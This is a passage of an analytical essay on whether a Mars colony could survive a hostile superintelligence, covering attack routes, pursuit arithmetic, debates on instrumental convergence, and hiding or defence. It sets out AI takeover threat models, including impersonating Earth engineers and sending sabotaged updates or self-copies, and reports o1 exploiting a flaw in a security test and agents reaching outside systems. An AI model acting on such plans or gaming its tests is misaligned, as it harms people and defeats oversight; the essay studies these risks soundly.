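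The same discussion contains no estimate of how long it would take to take over Mars. For a colony that already exists, the delay may not matter. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) describes Musk speculating about how much time remained to build a lasting colony on Mars before AI destroyed civilisation on Earth. Finishing the colony first would be enough if the disaster ended on Earth, but it would only give the settlers some extra years if a hostile superintelligence kept pursuing them.

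### An attacker that adapts

A hostile superintelligence could study a colony's quarantine rules and look for a gap in them. A virus can evolve, but it does not plan, and an asteroid follows the same orbit whether or not anyone has built a shelter.

Suppose, as an invented example, that danger can enter a colony through its supply ships, its radio link or its own computers. The settlers' defences stop 99 percent of threats on the ships, 90 percent on the radio link and 50 percent in the computers. A danger that arrives by one of these ways at random gets through in (1 + 10 + 50) ÷ 3, or about 20 percent of cases. An attacker that knows the defences chooses the computers and succeeds half the time. If it can keep trying, its chance of success after n attempts is:

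**1 − 0.5ⁿ**

If each attempt to reach the colony had an even chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 97 percent. Both sides would learn from failed attacks, so the real chance would change from one attempt to the next. The result would depend on which side learned faster, and a superintelligence is by definition the better learner. Better inspection of the ships would make the colony safer from accidents but would not affect the attacker.

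### By signal

A signal is the fastest way to reach Mars. According to the Canadian Space Agency's *Planet Mars in numbers*, the planet is between 55.7 and 401 million km from Earth, so one takes 3 to 22 minutes to arrive.

A young colony would have to keep this route open because it would depend on Earth for software, updates and advice. Today's astronauts rely heavily on people on the ground. *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations* (Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, 2024) describes a network of more than 80 people who stand ready during daytime operations to notice faults and help make decisions. When something unexpected happens, finding a creative solution is almost exclusively their job. A crew on Mars would have to handle emergencies without them, but would still want their help with less urgent problems.

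An attacker that controlled the antennas on Earth could imitate the engineers the settlers knew. It could send an air-system update that worked for a year and then failed, or a repair procedure with one wrong value. The settlers could not test the sender with quick questions, because a reply can take 45 minutes.

The delay also hinders the attacker, which cannot react at once to what happens in the colony. It could get round this by sending a program that makes its own decisions after it arrives, or even a copy of itself. If the copy filled one terabyte and the link carried 100 megabits a second (both invented figures), sending it would take:

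**8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁸ bits per second = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours**

The copy would also need a computer on Mars powerful enough to run it, and a small colony might not have one. But a simpler program would be enough to sabotage the air supply.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their AI agents had reached real outside systems during tests.

Settlers could switch off their receivers if they knew something was wrong and no longer needed anything from Earth. They would have some practice at living without contact, because the Sun comes between Earth and Mars about every 26 months and blocks communication for nearly two weeks. But switching off the receivers would not remove a harmful program that had arrived earlier, when people were still sending the messages from Earth.

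### By spacecraft or projectile

A ship takes eight to nine months to reach Mars on the route that uses the least fuel. The table compares this with the times for faster travellers, assuming they move in a straight line at a constant speed.

| Traveller | Mars at its closest | Mars at its farthest |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 3.1 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Probe at 10% of the speed of light | 31 minutes | 3.7 hours |
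| Probe at 1% of the speed of light | 5.2 hours | 37 hours |
| Ship on the most economical route | 8 to 9 months, with a departure every 26 months | – |

No existing engine comes close to these speeds. The fastest spacecraft so far, NASA's Parker Solar Probe, reached about 0.06 percent of the speed of light by falling towards the Sun.

The travel times also leave out acceleration, where a machine has its greatest advantage over a crew. At 1 g, the acceleration of gravity on Earth, a craft needs three and a half days and about 458 million km to reach 1 percent of the speed of light, so it would pass Mars before reaching that speed. At 100 g, it needs only 51 minutes and 4.6 million km. That acceleration would kill a crew, but the electronics in guided artillery shells survive more than 10,000 g.

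A probe that is meant to destroy a colony does not have to slow down. At 10 percent of the speed of light, the energy of a 1 kg object is:

**½ × 1 kg × (30,000,000 m/s)² = 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules**

This energy equals about 100 kilotons of TNT, or seven Hiroshima bombs. A one-gigawatt power station produces as much in just over five days, so an attacker with Earth's industry would have more than enough.

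Launching the object would be much harder. An electromagnetic gun that accelerated it at a million g would need a barrel 46,000 km long, more than the distance around Earth. A powerful laser could push it without a barrel, but nobody has launched a spacecraft that way. The object would also have to steer, because hitting a city 10 km wide from 55.7 million km away is like hitting a 2 cm coin from 110 km away.

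An attack on Mars does not need such speeds, however. An ordinary rocket could deliver a few nuclear warheads within about three years, even if the attacker had just missed a launch window and used the slowest route. That time would help the settlers only if they had somewhere else to go or some way to stop the rocket. Of all the ways to reach a colony, this one requires the least new technology, and people could do it themselves within a few years.

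A probe could also arrive unarmed and build what it needed. A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material and sends them onward. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes what one might do in a new planetary system. It would first collect raw material from asteroids and moons, then build smaller probes to survey the system. After securing the best sites, it would copy itself and leave some of the small probes as sentinels. It would then start the task its makers had given it.

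The paper is about exploration, and one of its example tasks is to build space habitats without disturbing planets that might have life. A hostile probe could begin in the same way. It might also go unnoticed. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, notes that small alien probes could be missed because astronomers have not observed most of the solar system at high resolution. It adds that small, light probes are the natural choice for fast interstellar flight because they need less fuel.

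### From within

The danger could also come from an AI that the settlers brought with them. A small colony is short of workers, and it cannot wait 45 minutes for advice when a pump fails. Vera (2025) argues in *From Space to Street* that a crew on Mars will need an integrated set of technologies to replace live support from Earth, and presents early work on the hardware and software. Isaacson describes machines that can do human work in factories, in offices and "on the surface of Mars".

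If the colony used the same AI as Earth, it would import the same faults. Suppose 10 percent of advanced AI designs contain a hidden fault that eventually makes them hostile. If Earth's AI turned hostile because of this fault, a copy on Mars would certainly have it too, while a separately developed design would have a 10 percent chance of having it. If separate teams built the two AIs using the same data and training methods, the chance would be somewhere in between.

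The route from within does not require the superintelligence on Earth to take any interest in Mars, or even to know that the colony exists. It is therefore a problem even for people who expect a hostile AI to stay on Earth.

However, the colony's computers might be too weak for the fault to matter. A flawed goal that makes a superintelligence deadly could be harmless in a system that only regulates water pumps. The settlers could also do without advanced AI, but then they would need more people to do the same work, and the colony would take longer to become self-sufficient. Developing a separate AI on Mars would be safer than importing one only if the settlers avoided making a hostile AI of their own.

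### How the routes combine

The attacker needs only one route to succeed. If the chances of success by signal, by spacecraft and from within are r₁, r₂ and r₃, and they are independent, then:

**c = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃)**

With invented values of 50, 85 and 30 percent for the three routes' chances of success, the chance that at least one succeeds, c, is 1 − 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.7, or about 95 percent, so the colony can be in great danger even if no single route is certain to work.

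But the chances are not really independent. If the superintelligence on Earth never attacks, for whatever reason, both the signal and the spacecraft drop out together. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of this and the other values stay the same. Then c falls to:

**1 − 0.7 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.15) = about 82 percent**

The difference between 95 and 82 percent matters a lot because Ord's estimate of the risk from unaligned AI is so high. If all of his 1 in 10 were a risk of extinction and s were 50 percent, the colony would remove about 0.26 percentage points of risk at 95 percent and 0.9 at 82 percent. Both are larger than the 0.04 points it removed for nuclear war. A colony that usually fails against AI could therefore still reduce extinction risk more from AI than from nuclear war, as long as c is not extremely close to 1.

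### Flight to the stars

People who accept that Mars is too close might try to leave the solar system. A pursuer that started later could still catch them if it was faster. If the ship travels at speed v₁ and leaves L years before a probe that travels at speed v₂, the probe catches it after:

**t = v₁ × L / (v₂ − v₁)**

A refugee ship travelling at 5 percent of the speed of light covers 2.5 light years in 50 years. If a probe then leaves Earth at 50 percent of the speed of light, it gains 0.45 light years on the ship every year and catches it after about five and a half years, 2.8 light years from Earth. The nearest star after the Sun is 4.2 light years away, so refugees headed there would be about two-thirds of the way.

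The table shows how the result changes with the lead and with the speeds, given as fractions of the speed of light. It leaves out acceleration time and assumes the pursuer knows where the ship is.

| Ship | Lead | Probe | Time until the probe catches the ship | Distance from Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 years | 10% | 50 years | 5 light years |
| 5% | 50 years | 50% | 5.6 years | 2.8 light years |
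| 5% | 500 years | 50% | 56 years | 28 light years |
| 45% | 50 years | 50% | 450 years | 225 light years |
| 50% | 50 years | 50% | Never | – |

A slow ship with a 500-year lead has much less time than a fast ship with a 50-year lead. But a ship that travels at even 5 percent of the speed of light is far beyond present technology, and the people on board would need to keep it working for about 85 years to reach the nearest star.

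Peaceful explorers face a similar problem. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) examines the risk that a later, faster probe will overtake one that leaves now. Kennedy found in 2006 that if speeds grow exponentially, there is a departure time that minimizes the total time spent waiting and travelling. Refugees cannot choose when to leave, so they have to use the engines they have, while their pursuer can wait for better ones.

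The speed of light also limits the pursuer. The 2017 paper points out that exponential growth in spacecraft speed has to end as craft approach that limit. A superintelligence could travel almost 20 times as fast as a ship moving at 5 percent of the speed of light, but only about a tenth faster than one moving at 90 percent. If the ship at 90 percent had a 50-year lead, a probe at 99 percent would need 500 years to catch it.

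### Probes for the whole universe

The figure of 50 percent comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013). To investigate why people see no signs of aliens, Armstrong and Sandberg worked out how easily a civilisation could spread to other galaxies. In their example, humans send the probes and no one is trying to escape them.

They use "exploratory engineering", which means looking for machines that do not exist yet but are compatible with known physics and that future engineers could plausibly build. They assume that people will eventually be able to reproduce anything that happens in nature and to automate any task that anyone can perform.

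The replicator is the part of the probe that copies itself after landing. Armstrong and Sandberg give it a mass of 30 grams, including an AI and small manipulator arms. They compare it with an acorn, which can weigh a gram and still build an oak tree from air, water and soil. Their upper limit is 500 tons, taken from a self-replicating probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980, which would take 500 years to copy itself.

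The replicator needs a rocket only to slow down when it arrives, because launchers fixed in space would accelerate it with power from the Sun. To collect this power, machines would take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of mirrors and solar collectors. They would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface. Each new collector would supply energy for mining more material, so the work would speed up. It would take about 31 years, with most of the planet taken apart in the last four.

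Armstrong and Sandberg then calculated how long the swarm would need to collect enough energy to send probes to every galaxy within reach. They allowed for losses in the collectors and launchers, and for probes that would hit dust on the way.

| Rocket for slowing down | Mass at launch | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
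| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| None | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 40 | 24 minutes |

The six hours in the title are the longest of these times. Probes without a rocket would rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them relative to distant galaxies, so they would be of little use for visiting a nearby star. After the first wave, the probes in each galaxy would build their own swarms and send replicators to its other stars.

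Mars is within reach of a mind that can do this. But before it had the swarm, a pursuer would find even one of the slower probes hard to power. A 35-tonne probe at half the speed of light has 4.9 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy, roughly four-fifths of the energy humanity now uses in a year. If the pursuer had to take Mercury apart first, the refugees' lead in the earlier chase would grow from 50 years to 81. The probe would then need nine years to catch up with the ship, about half a year longer than it would need to reach the nearest star, so the refugees could arrive there about five years before it.

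A pursuer that only wanted to destroy the ship could do so with much less energy. A 1 kg projectile at half the speed of light has about 1/35,000 as much energy as the 35-tonne probe. A one-gigawatt power station could produce that much energy in a little over five months, though the projectile would still have to find and hit a small target trillions of kilometres away.

Armstrong and Sandberg also consider fugitives as one reason why a civilisation might spread. Because the universe is expanding, some groups could leave so fast, and aim so far away, that nobody could catch them. A dominant group that wanted to prevent this would do best to reach their destinations first. It could fill most of the reachable universe with "police probes", which might do nothing except stop others from settling. If a hostile superintelligence did the same, refugees could outrun every pursuer and still find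 a probe at their destination.

These results are much less certain than the travel times to Mars. Armstrong and Sandberg name the density of dust between galaxies and the efficiency of the rockets as the weakest parts of their design. If there were ten times as many large dust particles, probes would have trouble getting beyond the nearest galaxies. Space inside the Milky Way contains far more dust, so a launch from the Sun might need staging points outside the galaxy. Their fission rocket would use 90 percent of the energy its fuel could theoretically release, while they put current reactor designs at just over 50 percent.

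The mass of the replicator matters even more. If each replicator weighed 500 tons, collecting the energy would take between 754 and 11,400 years instead of minutes or hours. That delay would matter to a pursuer trying to catch a ship, though hardly to a civilisation with millions of years to spare. Nobody has built a machine of any size that can copy itself from raw rock, and no superintelligence exists that could design one.

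## Would it come, and could a colony hide, defend itself or get away?

A superintelligence that controlled Earth's industry could probably reach a colony on Mars. Whether it would try depends on its goals. Even if it did try, it might fail if the settlers could hide, fight it off or escape.

### Why it might come

In one version of his conversation with Hassabis, Musk answered that an AI might not follow people to Mars. This sounds plausible, because few goals involve a town there. The usual reply is "instrumental convergence", the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012. Whether an AI wants to cure a disease or calculate the digits of pi, it can do more with more energy, material and computers, and it can do nothing if someone switches it off.

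A colony could matter to such an AI because it occupies useful land and material, or because its people might become rivals. The second reason is stronger. Settlers who can keep an advanced civilisation going might one day build a superintelligence with other goals. Let q be the chance that this happens, L the loss the first AI would suffer, and K the cost of destroying the colony now. An attack pays if:

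**q × L > K**

If a rocket with a few warheads used a billionth of the AI's resources, and a rival would take half of them, an attack would be worthwhile whenever q was above 2 in a billion. An AI that placed some value on the settlers' lives would add their deaths to K, and if q were tiny, valuing their lives even slightly could be enough to save them.

### A large solar system

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky disputes some optimists' argument that a superintelligence would leave people alone because space holds so much more than Earth does. Earth catches about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it would lose that share of the energy by leaving a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of $170 billion, for $77.18,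 which he could easily afford but has no reason to give.

Mars is smaller than Earth and farther from the Sun, so on the same scale a gap that let sunlight reach it would cost about $9.40. The lower price is not a reason to leave the gap either. But settlers who already lived on nuclear power and lamps could cope with losing sunlight much better than people on Earth.

Settlers could not count on trade to protect them. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, one country needs 26 hours to make a set of hot dogs and buns, and the other needs 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively good at and they trade, they need 25 and 45 hours. But this result assumes that both countries survive. When cars arrived, many horses' work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. A superintelligence might likewise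 gain more by taking a colony's land and reactors than by trading with the settlers.

An AI that doesn't care about people could still kill them. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that humans tend to die as a side effect when such an AI uses the world's resources for its own ends. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online material for his 2025 book with Yudkowsky, describes this as the most likely outcome of a rush to build smarter-than-human AI. A side effect on Earth might not reach Mars, so settlers have a better chance with an indifferent AI than with one that regards them as rivals.

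How long that chance lasts depends on whether the AI would ever stop seeking more. Yudkowsky expects companies to train AI systems to be persistent, because persistent systems solve harder problems. He cites a security test of OpenAI's o1 model in which the target software failed to start. The model found another flaw in the test, started a new copy of the software and made it print the answer. He adds that even a lazy AI might build a hard-working one to save itself effort.

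This shows that o1 persisted at a task it had been given, but not that an AI would want the whole solar system. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) discusses a recent article by Popov, who thinks a rational AI would not expand into space at all, because people explore space largely for prestige. The paper accepts his account of human motives but argues that what is rational depends on the goal. An AI that wanted to preserve knowledge or keep its options open would have good reason to send out at least a few quiet probes.

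### Critics of instrumental convergence

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power helps with many goals but doubts that AI systems will therefore seize it. He writes that more money would help him too, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Anyone arguing that humanity is in danger has to show that many AI systems would want power so much that they would permanently disempower everyone to get it.

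Thorstad accepts that training can produce slightly wrong goals. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. He thinks more capable systems are less likely to make such mistakes. He asked GPT-4o, an older language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. The model refused to speed up its research by giving everyone tumours. This is weak evidence, because a system can give the right answer in a conversation and still act differently when it has real power.

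Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to support the thesis mathematically in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between states, and shutdown is a single state that it can never leave. Staying on keeps many more states within reach. Most ways of shuffling the agent's values among the outcomes favour staying on. With shutdown and nine other outcomes, for example, shutdown comes first in only one in ten random rankings.

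Thorstad replies that this kind of counting would also support absurd conclusions. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can only count sheep. By the same reasoning, most agents would go to Dreamland and stay there. He also points out that the values an agent acquires in training are not random. A decent person who meets an old lady at a crossing could rob, blackmail or murder her, but having many bad options does not make that person more likely to choose one.

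The counting argument suggests that a colony is in danger too, since very few of the ways to arrange the matter on Mars include a living city. Thorstad's objection applies here as well. But his criticisms mostly lower p, the chance of the disaster, and with it the need for a colony. They mostly don't lower c, the chance that the disaster also destroys the colony, because the colony matters only if a superintelligence has already killed everyone on Earth, and an AI that has done this lacks the scruples that stop people from robbing banks.

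Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence but thinks it may predict little, because we cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. He considers it more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. A superintelligence that already controlled Earth would be such an agent.

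A commenter on *Space settlement and the time of perils* asks why an AI would bother to kill the Sentinelese, an isolated people on an island in the Indian Ocean. Many of the possible answers, such as a need to turn everything into computers, would also apply to a remote colony. Kindness or curiosity about living things could lead an AI to spare settlers, but it would probably then spare some people on Earth too, and humanity would survive without the colony. A colony helps only if the AI kills everyone on Earth but not the settlers, for example because its goals concern Earth alone or because it breaks down soon afterwards.

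### If it used Earth first

An indifferent superintelligence might use up Earth's resources before it turned to Mars, because nearby material takes the least effort to get. People mine iron on Earth for the same reason, although the asteroids contain plenty. *On eating the sun* adds that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light years, so Mars might be a low priority.

The delay depends on how fast the AI's industry grows:

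**time = doubling time × log₂(final energy use ÷ present energy use)**

Humanity now uses energy at a rate of about 19 trillion watts. The sunlight that reaches Earth carries about 9,000 times as much power. Energy use would have to double about 13 times to match that, and about 44 times to match the Sun's whole output.

| Industry doubles every | Uses all the sunlight reaching Earth after | Uses the Sun's whole output after |
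|---|---|---|
| Month | 1.1 years | 3.7 years |
| Year | 13 years | 44 years |
| 5 years | 66 years | 221 years |
| 20 years | 263 years | 884 years |

Several generations of settlers could live in peace at the slower rates, but at the faster ones the delay is shorter than the time Musk expects it to take to build the city. None of these delays is guaranteed, because an AI can mine Earth and send a rocket to Mars at the same time, and one guarding against a rival would have no reason to wait.

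### Thorstad and Rendall on settlement

Thorstad had criticised the case for space settlement in an earlier article, *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023). Many people who consider the present very dangerous also believe that preventing extinction is enormously valuable, because humanity could have a long future. Thorstad points out that high risk makes a long future unlikely, which reduces the value of preventing any one disaster, because another is likely to follow.

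His argument has an exception. If the danger is high for N centuries and then drops to a very low level, whoever gets through this "time of perils" can expect a long future. With a risk r in each dangerous century, the chance of getting through is:

**(1 − r)ᴺ**

The table uses his example of a 20 percent risk per century. The last column assumes a later risk of 0.1 percent per century and shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries like the present one.

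| Length of the dangerous period | Chance of getting through | Value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64% | 16 centuries |
| 5 centuries | 33% | 8.3 centuries |
| 10 centuries | 11% | 2.8 centuries |
| 20 centuries | 1.2% | 0.4 centuries |
| 50 centuries | 0.001% | 0.1 centuries |

Thorstad then concludes that settlement could not end the dangerous period soon. Colonies would help most against natural disasters, which account for very little of the risk in Ord's figures. He finds it hard to believe that a superintelligence could take over Earth and then fail to overcome a small colony on Mars. People spread over many light years might have years to prepare for a threat from another star, but he expects this protection to be many millennia away.

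In 2024 Matthew Rendall replied in *Space settlement and the time of perils* that with enough settlements, only a few would have to survive. He questions Ord's view that misaligned AI would strike almost all worlds together. An AI that spreads by signal needs someone to receive the signal, and some groups would have left Earth to get away from everyone else. They might cut contact, protect themselves with a superintelligence of their own, or give up modern technology. Rendall admits that none of these measures would be guaranteed to work, since people in totalitarian states managed to listen to foreign radio and a superintelligence might be very good at tempting settlers to tune in.

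A commenter answered that an AI bent on killing everyone would not need the colony to have a receiver. Sending an automated probe is far easier than sending a colony, so the AI could use one to hunt the settlers down. Rendall thought an AI would need strange motives to attack hermits. That may depend on whether the AI would see them as future rivals.

The following formula combines the two positions. If each of n settlements has a chance g of successfully cutting itself off, and there is a chance k that a pursuer destroys them all anyway, the chance that at least one survives is:

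**(1 − k) × [1 − (1 − g)ⁿ]**

With invented values of g = 10 percent and k = 80 percent, ten settlements have a 13 percent chance and a hundred have a 20 percent chance. More settlements make it more likely that at least one can keep out a hostile signal, but they don't protect against a pursuer that doesn't rely on signals.

Giving up technology might protect people on a planet with breathable air, but Earth is the only one known. Settlers on Mars would suffocate without technology. A settlement without telescopes also could not see a probe coming, as Rendall concedes.

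### Hiding

A colony that stops transmitting would still appear in Earth's records. SpaceX's plan calls for thousands of public launches to Mars, so an AI on Earth would know where to look. Settlers could try to move somewhere else in secret, but they would still give off heat. If a space habitat for a million people used 10 kilowatts per person, it would have to get rid of 10 billion watts. A surface at room temperature, about 300 kelvin, sheds 459 watts per square metre, so the habitat would need:

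**10,000,000,000 ÷ 459 = about 22 million square metres, or 22 km²**

An infrared telescope could search for such a surface. A smaller group would be harder to find but would also struggle to keep its machines running. Settlers underground could store some heat in the surrounding rock, although the ground would slowly warm. Hiding might work against an AI that was not looking very hard.

### A colony with a friendly superintelligence

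Rendall argues that defenders would have the advantage over an attacker who had to cross a huge distance, at least if they could see the attack coming. He adds that most scholars who use the concept of an offence-defence balance think it tends to favour defence on Earth.

Jordan Stone disagrees in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, from 2025. He points out that nuclear weapons could take less than an hour to destroy a country that took thousands of years to build. He expects destructive technology to stay ahead of defences, so even a superintelligence with good goals could not reliably stop a hostile one. The hostile AI would be especially dangerous if it did not care about its own survival, because it could use weapons that would destroy everyone, including itself. A commenter on his essay replies that most of the disasters he lists either allow some defence,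 as self-replicating probes do, or rest on doubtful physics.

Energy beams show how much the answer depends on distance. Deudney has warned of giant lasers that could strike across the inner solar system, and Rendall wondered whether such weapons could work between stars. Even a perfect laser beam spreads out. At its target, the bright central spot has a width of about:

**2.44 × wavelength × distance ÷ width of the mirror**

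A laser near Earth using one-micrometre infrared light and a 10-metre mirror would produce a spot 14 km wide on Mars at its closest approach. A 1 km mirror would narrow the spot to about 136 metres, small enough to target part of a city. From the nearest star, the same 1 km mirror would produce a spot 97,000 km wide, nearly eight times the width of Earth. Distance therefore protects well against lasers from another star, but less well against lasers from a neighbouring planet. One of Rendall's commenters suggests that defenders could place a mirror in front of their most important sites.

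A superintelligence on Mars would start with much less industry than one on Earth. If industry is proportional to population, a colony of a million has about 1/8,000 of Earth's. It would take 13 doublings to close that gap, so if both industries double every year, the colony stays 13 years behind. The colony might still win if attacking across space were thousands of times harder than defending, but nobody knows whether it is.

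If the colony did hold out, its own friendly superintelligence would have protected it more than its distance from Earth. People who knew how to build such an AI could protect far more lives by building one on Earth first. The colony's AI would matter only if its builders succeeded where those on Earth failed. This could happen if the settlers were more cautious. But Earth could receive their method by radio within minutes, so it would still fail only if somebody there ignored the method or heard of it too late.

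### Escape beyond the horizon

Only the expansion of the universe could put a colony permanently beyond a pursuer's reach. Distant galaxies are moving apart and the expansion is speeding up, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach the most distant ones. Astronomers call the limit of its reach a cosmic event horizon, which *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) defines as the distance that light can travel from now until the end of the universe.

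The horizon is about 16 billion light years away. Its redshift is about 1.8, according to the encyclopedia, so the light astronomers now receive from galaxies there has stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength. Astronomers can still see galaxies beyond the horizon, because the light left them long ago, but no one will ever see them as they are today.

By the usual definition of a galaxy's speed, galaxies more than roughly 14 billion light years away now recede faster than light, yet light sent today can still reach those only a little beyond that distance. Faster-than-light recession in this sense therefore doesn't explain the horizon, as Pössel (2019) shows in *Cosmic event horizons and the light-speed limit for relative radial motion*. Pössel also shows that the horizon can be explained by light failing to catch up with galaxies if relative speed is defined differently, using a definition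 taken from Einstein's theory.

To escape, refugees would have to get so far ahead that the gap between them and any pursuer grew faster than the pursuer could close it. Suppose they leave L years before the pursuer, and both keep a constant speed relative to the galaxies they pass. If L is much less than 16 billion years, the slowest speed at which the refugees stay out of reach for ever is about:

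**pursuer's speed × (1 − L ÷ 16 billion)**

| Lead over the pursuer | Slowest speed that works, as a share of the pursuer's |
|---|---|
| 50 years | 99.9999997% |
| 1 million years | 99.994% |
| 1 billion years | 94% |

Refugees with a 50-year lead can escape only if they are no more than three parts in a billion slower than their pursuer. The expansion of the universe therefore helps them very little unless their lead is hundreds of millions of years. If the pursuer can travel at close to the speed of light, the refugees must too.

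Accelerating a 1,000-tonne ship to 99 percent of the speed of light would take about 5.5 × 10²³ joules, or roughly 900 years of humanity's present energy use, even with a perfect engine. The ship would need more energy to hold its speed, because a coasting ship slows down relative to the galaxies around it as the universe expands. Gravity holds the Milky Way and its neighbours together, so the refugees would have to leave all of these galaxies before the expansion could carry them out of reach. It would not protect a colony on Mars or around any star in this galaxy.

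### Whether the colony could come first

Settlers can attempt these defences only if their colony is established before a hostile superintelligence arrives. The astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) argues in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* that it probably would not be. He thinks superintelligence could appear within a few decades, whereas a self-sustaining civilisation on several planets may take many decades or centuries to build. Software can improve almost without physical limits, but spacecraft need energy and materials and have to keep people alive.

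Garrett suggests that this may be why astronomers have found no signs of other civilisations. If AI destroys each one within 100 to 200 years of its first radio signals, few would exist at the same time. He uses the Drake equation, which multiplies the factors that determine how many civilisations are sending radio signals. With optimistic values for the origin of life and intelligence, it becomes:

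**number of civilisations in the galaxy = 0.01 × lifetime in years**

A lifetime of 100 to 200 years gives one or two civilisations. But Garrett notes that biologists often suggest values many orders of magnitude lower for the origin of life and intelligence. If they are right, AI isn't needed to explain the silence.

The lack of any detected alien activity is also relevant to whether a superintelligence would pursue people into space. Garrett points out that machines are well suited to spreading through the galaxy, yet nobody has detected any doing so. If hostile superintelligences were common and always expanded, astronomers might expect to see signs of them. The lack of detections could mean that they are rare, stay at home, destroy themselves along with their makers, or expand using quiet probes like those described in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*.

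Garrett's claim about timing does not depend on aliens. Suppose superintelligence has the same chance of arriving every year, with an even chance of arriving within M years. A colony that becomes independent in T years comes first with a chance of:

**0.5^(T / M)**

| Even chance of superintelligence within | Colony independent in 30 years | In 50 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |
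| 25 years | 44% | 25% | 6% |
| 50 years | 66% | 50% | 25% |
| 100 years | 81% | 71% | 50% |

If Garrett's "few decades" means about 25 years and the colony takes 50 to 100, the colony has a 6 to 25 percent chance of being ready before superintelligence arrives. The two dates are linked, because better AI would also speed up work on the colony, as Garrett recognises. But people would then be relying on AI to help finish the colony before its more advanced successors arrived, a difficulty Brown also saw in 1999.

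A hostile superintelligence could still pursue a colony founded before the AI existed. Delaying superintelligence would help the colony more than a slightly faster rocket programme would, and it would also help everyone on Earth.

### More places to build a dangerous AI

Garrett also sees settlement as a way to test different kinds of AI at widely separated outposts. If one test went wrong, the other outposts would survive and learn from it. He assumes that distance would contain the failure, which is reasonable for a weak system. But a hostile superintelligence produced by one of the tests could pursue people between Earth and Mars equally easily in either direction.

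Stone draws the opposite conclusion, because every independent settlement is another place where someone could build a dangerous AI, even if people elsewhere have learned to build safe ones. The danger may depend on where people live as well as on how many of them work on AI. An AI treaty would be harder to enforce between planets, rival settlements might race each other, and a colony short of workers would have strong reasons to automate.

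Even one colony could add more risk than it removes. In the earlier examples, a colony lowered the risk from AI by 0.26 to 0.9 percentage points. A 1 percent chance of the colony creating a superintelligence that destroyed both worlds would cancel even the larger benefit.

Stone proposes a system of government that spreads ahead of the settlers, watches for dangerous research and can stop it. He thinks it may require a friendly superintelligence, and he admits that the idea sounds authoritarian. The system has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's Sysop, because an error in it would affect every world it governed. Stone would rather settle the stars later than let settlements spread beyond anyone's control.

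### AI disasters short of superintelligence

AI could cause a disaster without being able to pursue people. Garrett warns that rival groups are likely to use AI as a weapon before it becomes superintelligent. Systems that make military decisions in seconds could turn a small conflict into a nuclear war that nobody intended. Such a system has no goal of killing settlers on Mars, and it might not survive the war.

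Distance can help in these cases, though not equally in all of them.

| AI disaster | Would it reach Mars? | What the colony would need |
|---|---|---|
| AI escalates a nuclear war | Probably not, unless the colony is a target | Independence from Earth's supplies |
| Someone uses AI to design a pathogen | Only with an infected ship or a deliberate release | Strict quarantine |
| Automated cyberattack shuts down industry | Yes, if the colony's computers accept software from Earth | Separate systems and manual controls |
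| People gradually hand over control to AI | Probably, if the colony relies on the same systems | Its own institutions and technology |
| Hostile superintelligence | Very likely, if it has a reason to come | A friendly superintelligence of its own |

The share of lesser disasters makes a large difference to the colony's value. In the earlier example, with Ord's 1 in 10 and a 50 percent chance of surviving alone, a colony that a superintelligence destroyed 95 percent of the time removed about 0.26 percentage points of risk. Now suppose that a fifth of the risk comes from lesser disasters that would reach the colony only 30 percent of the time. The colony then removes:

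**10% × (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05) × 0.5 = 0.9 percentage points**

More than three-quarters of that benefit comes from the lesser disasters. They may make up less than the assumed fifth of the extinction risk, because they are the disasters that people on Earth are most likely to survive. A nuclear war started by an AI would produce no more soot than one started by people, so the crop models in which more than a billion people still have food apply to both.
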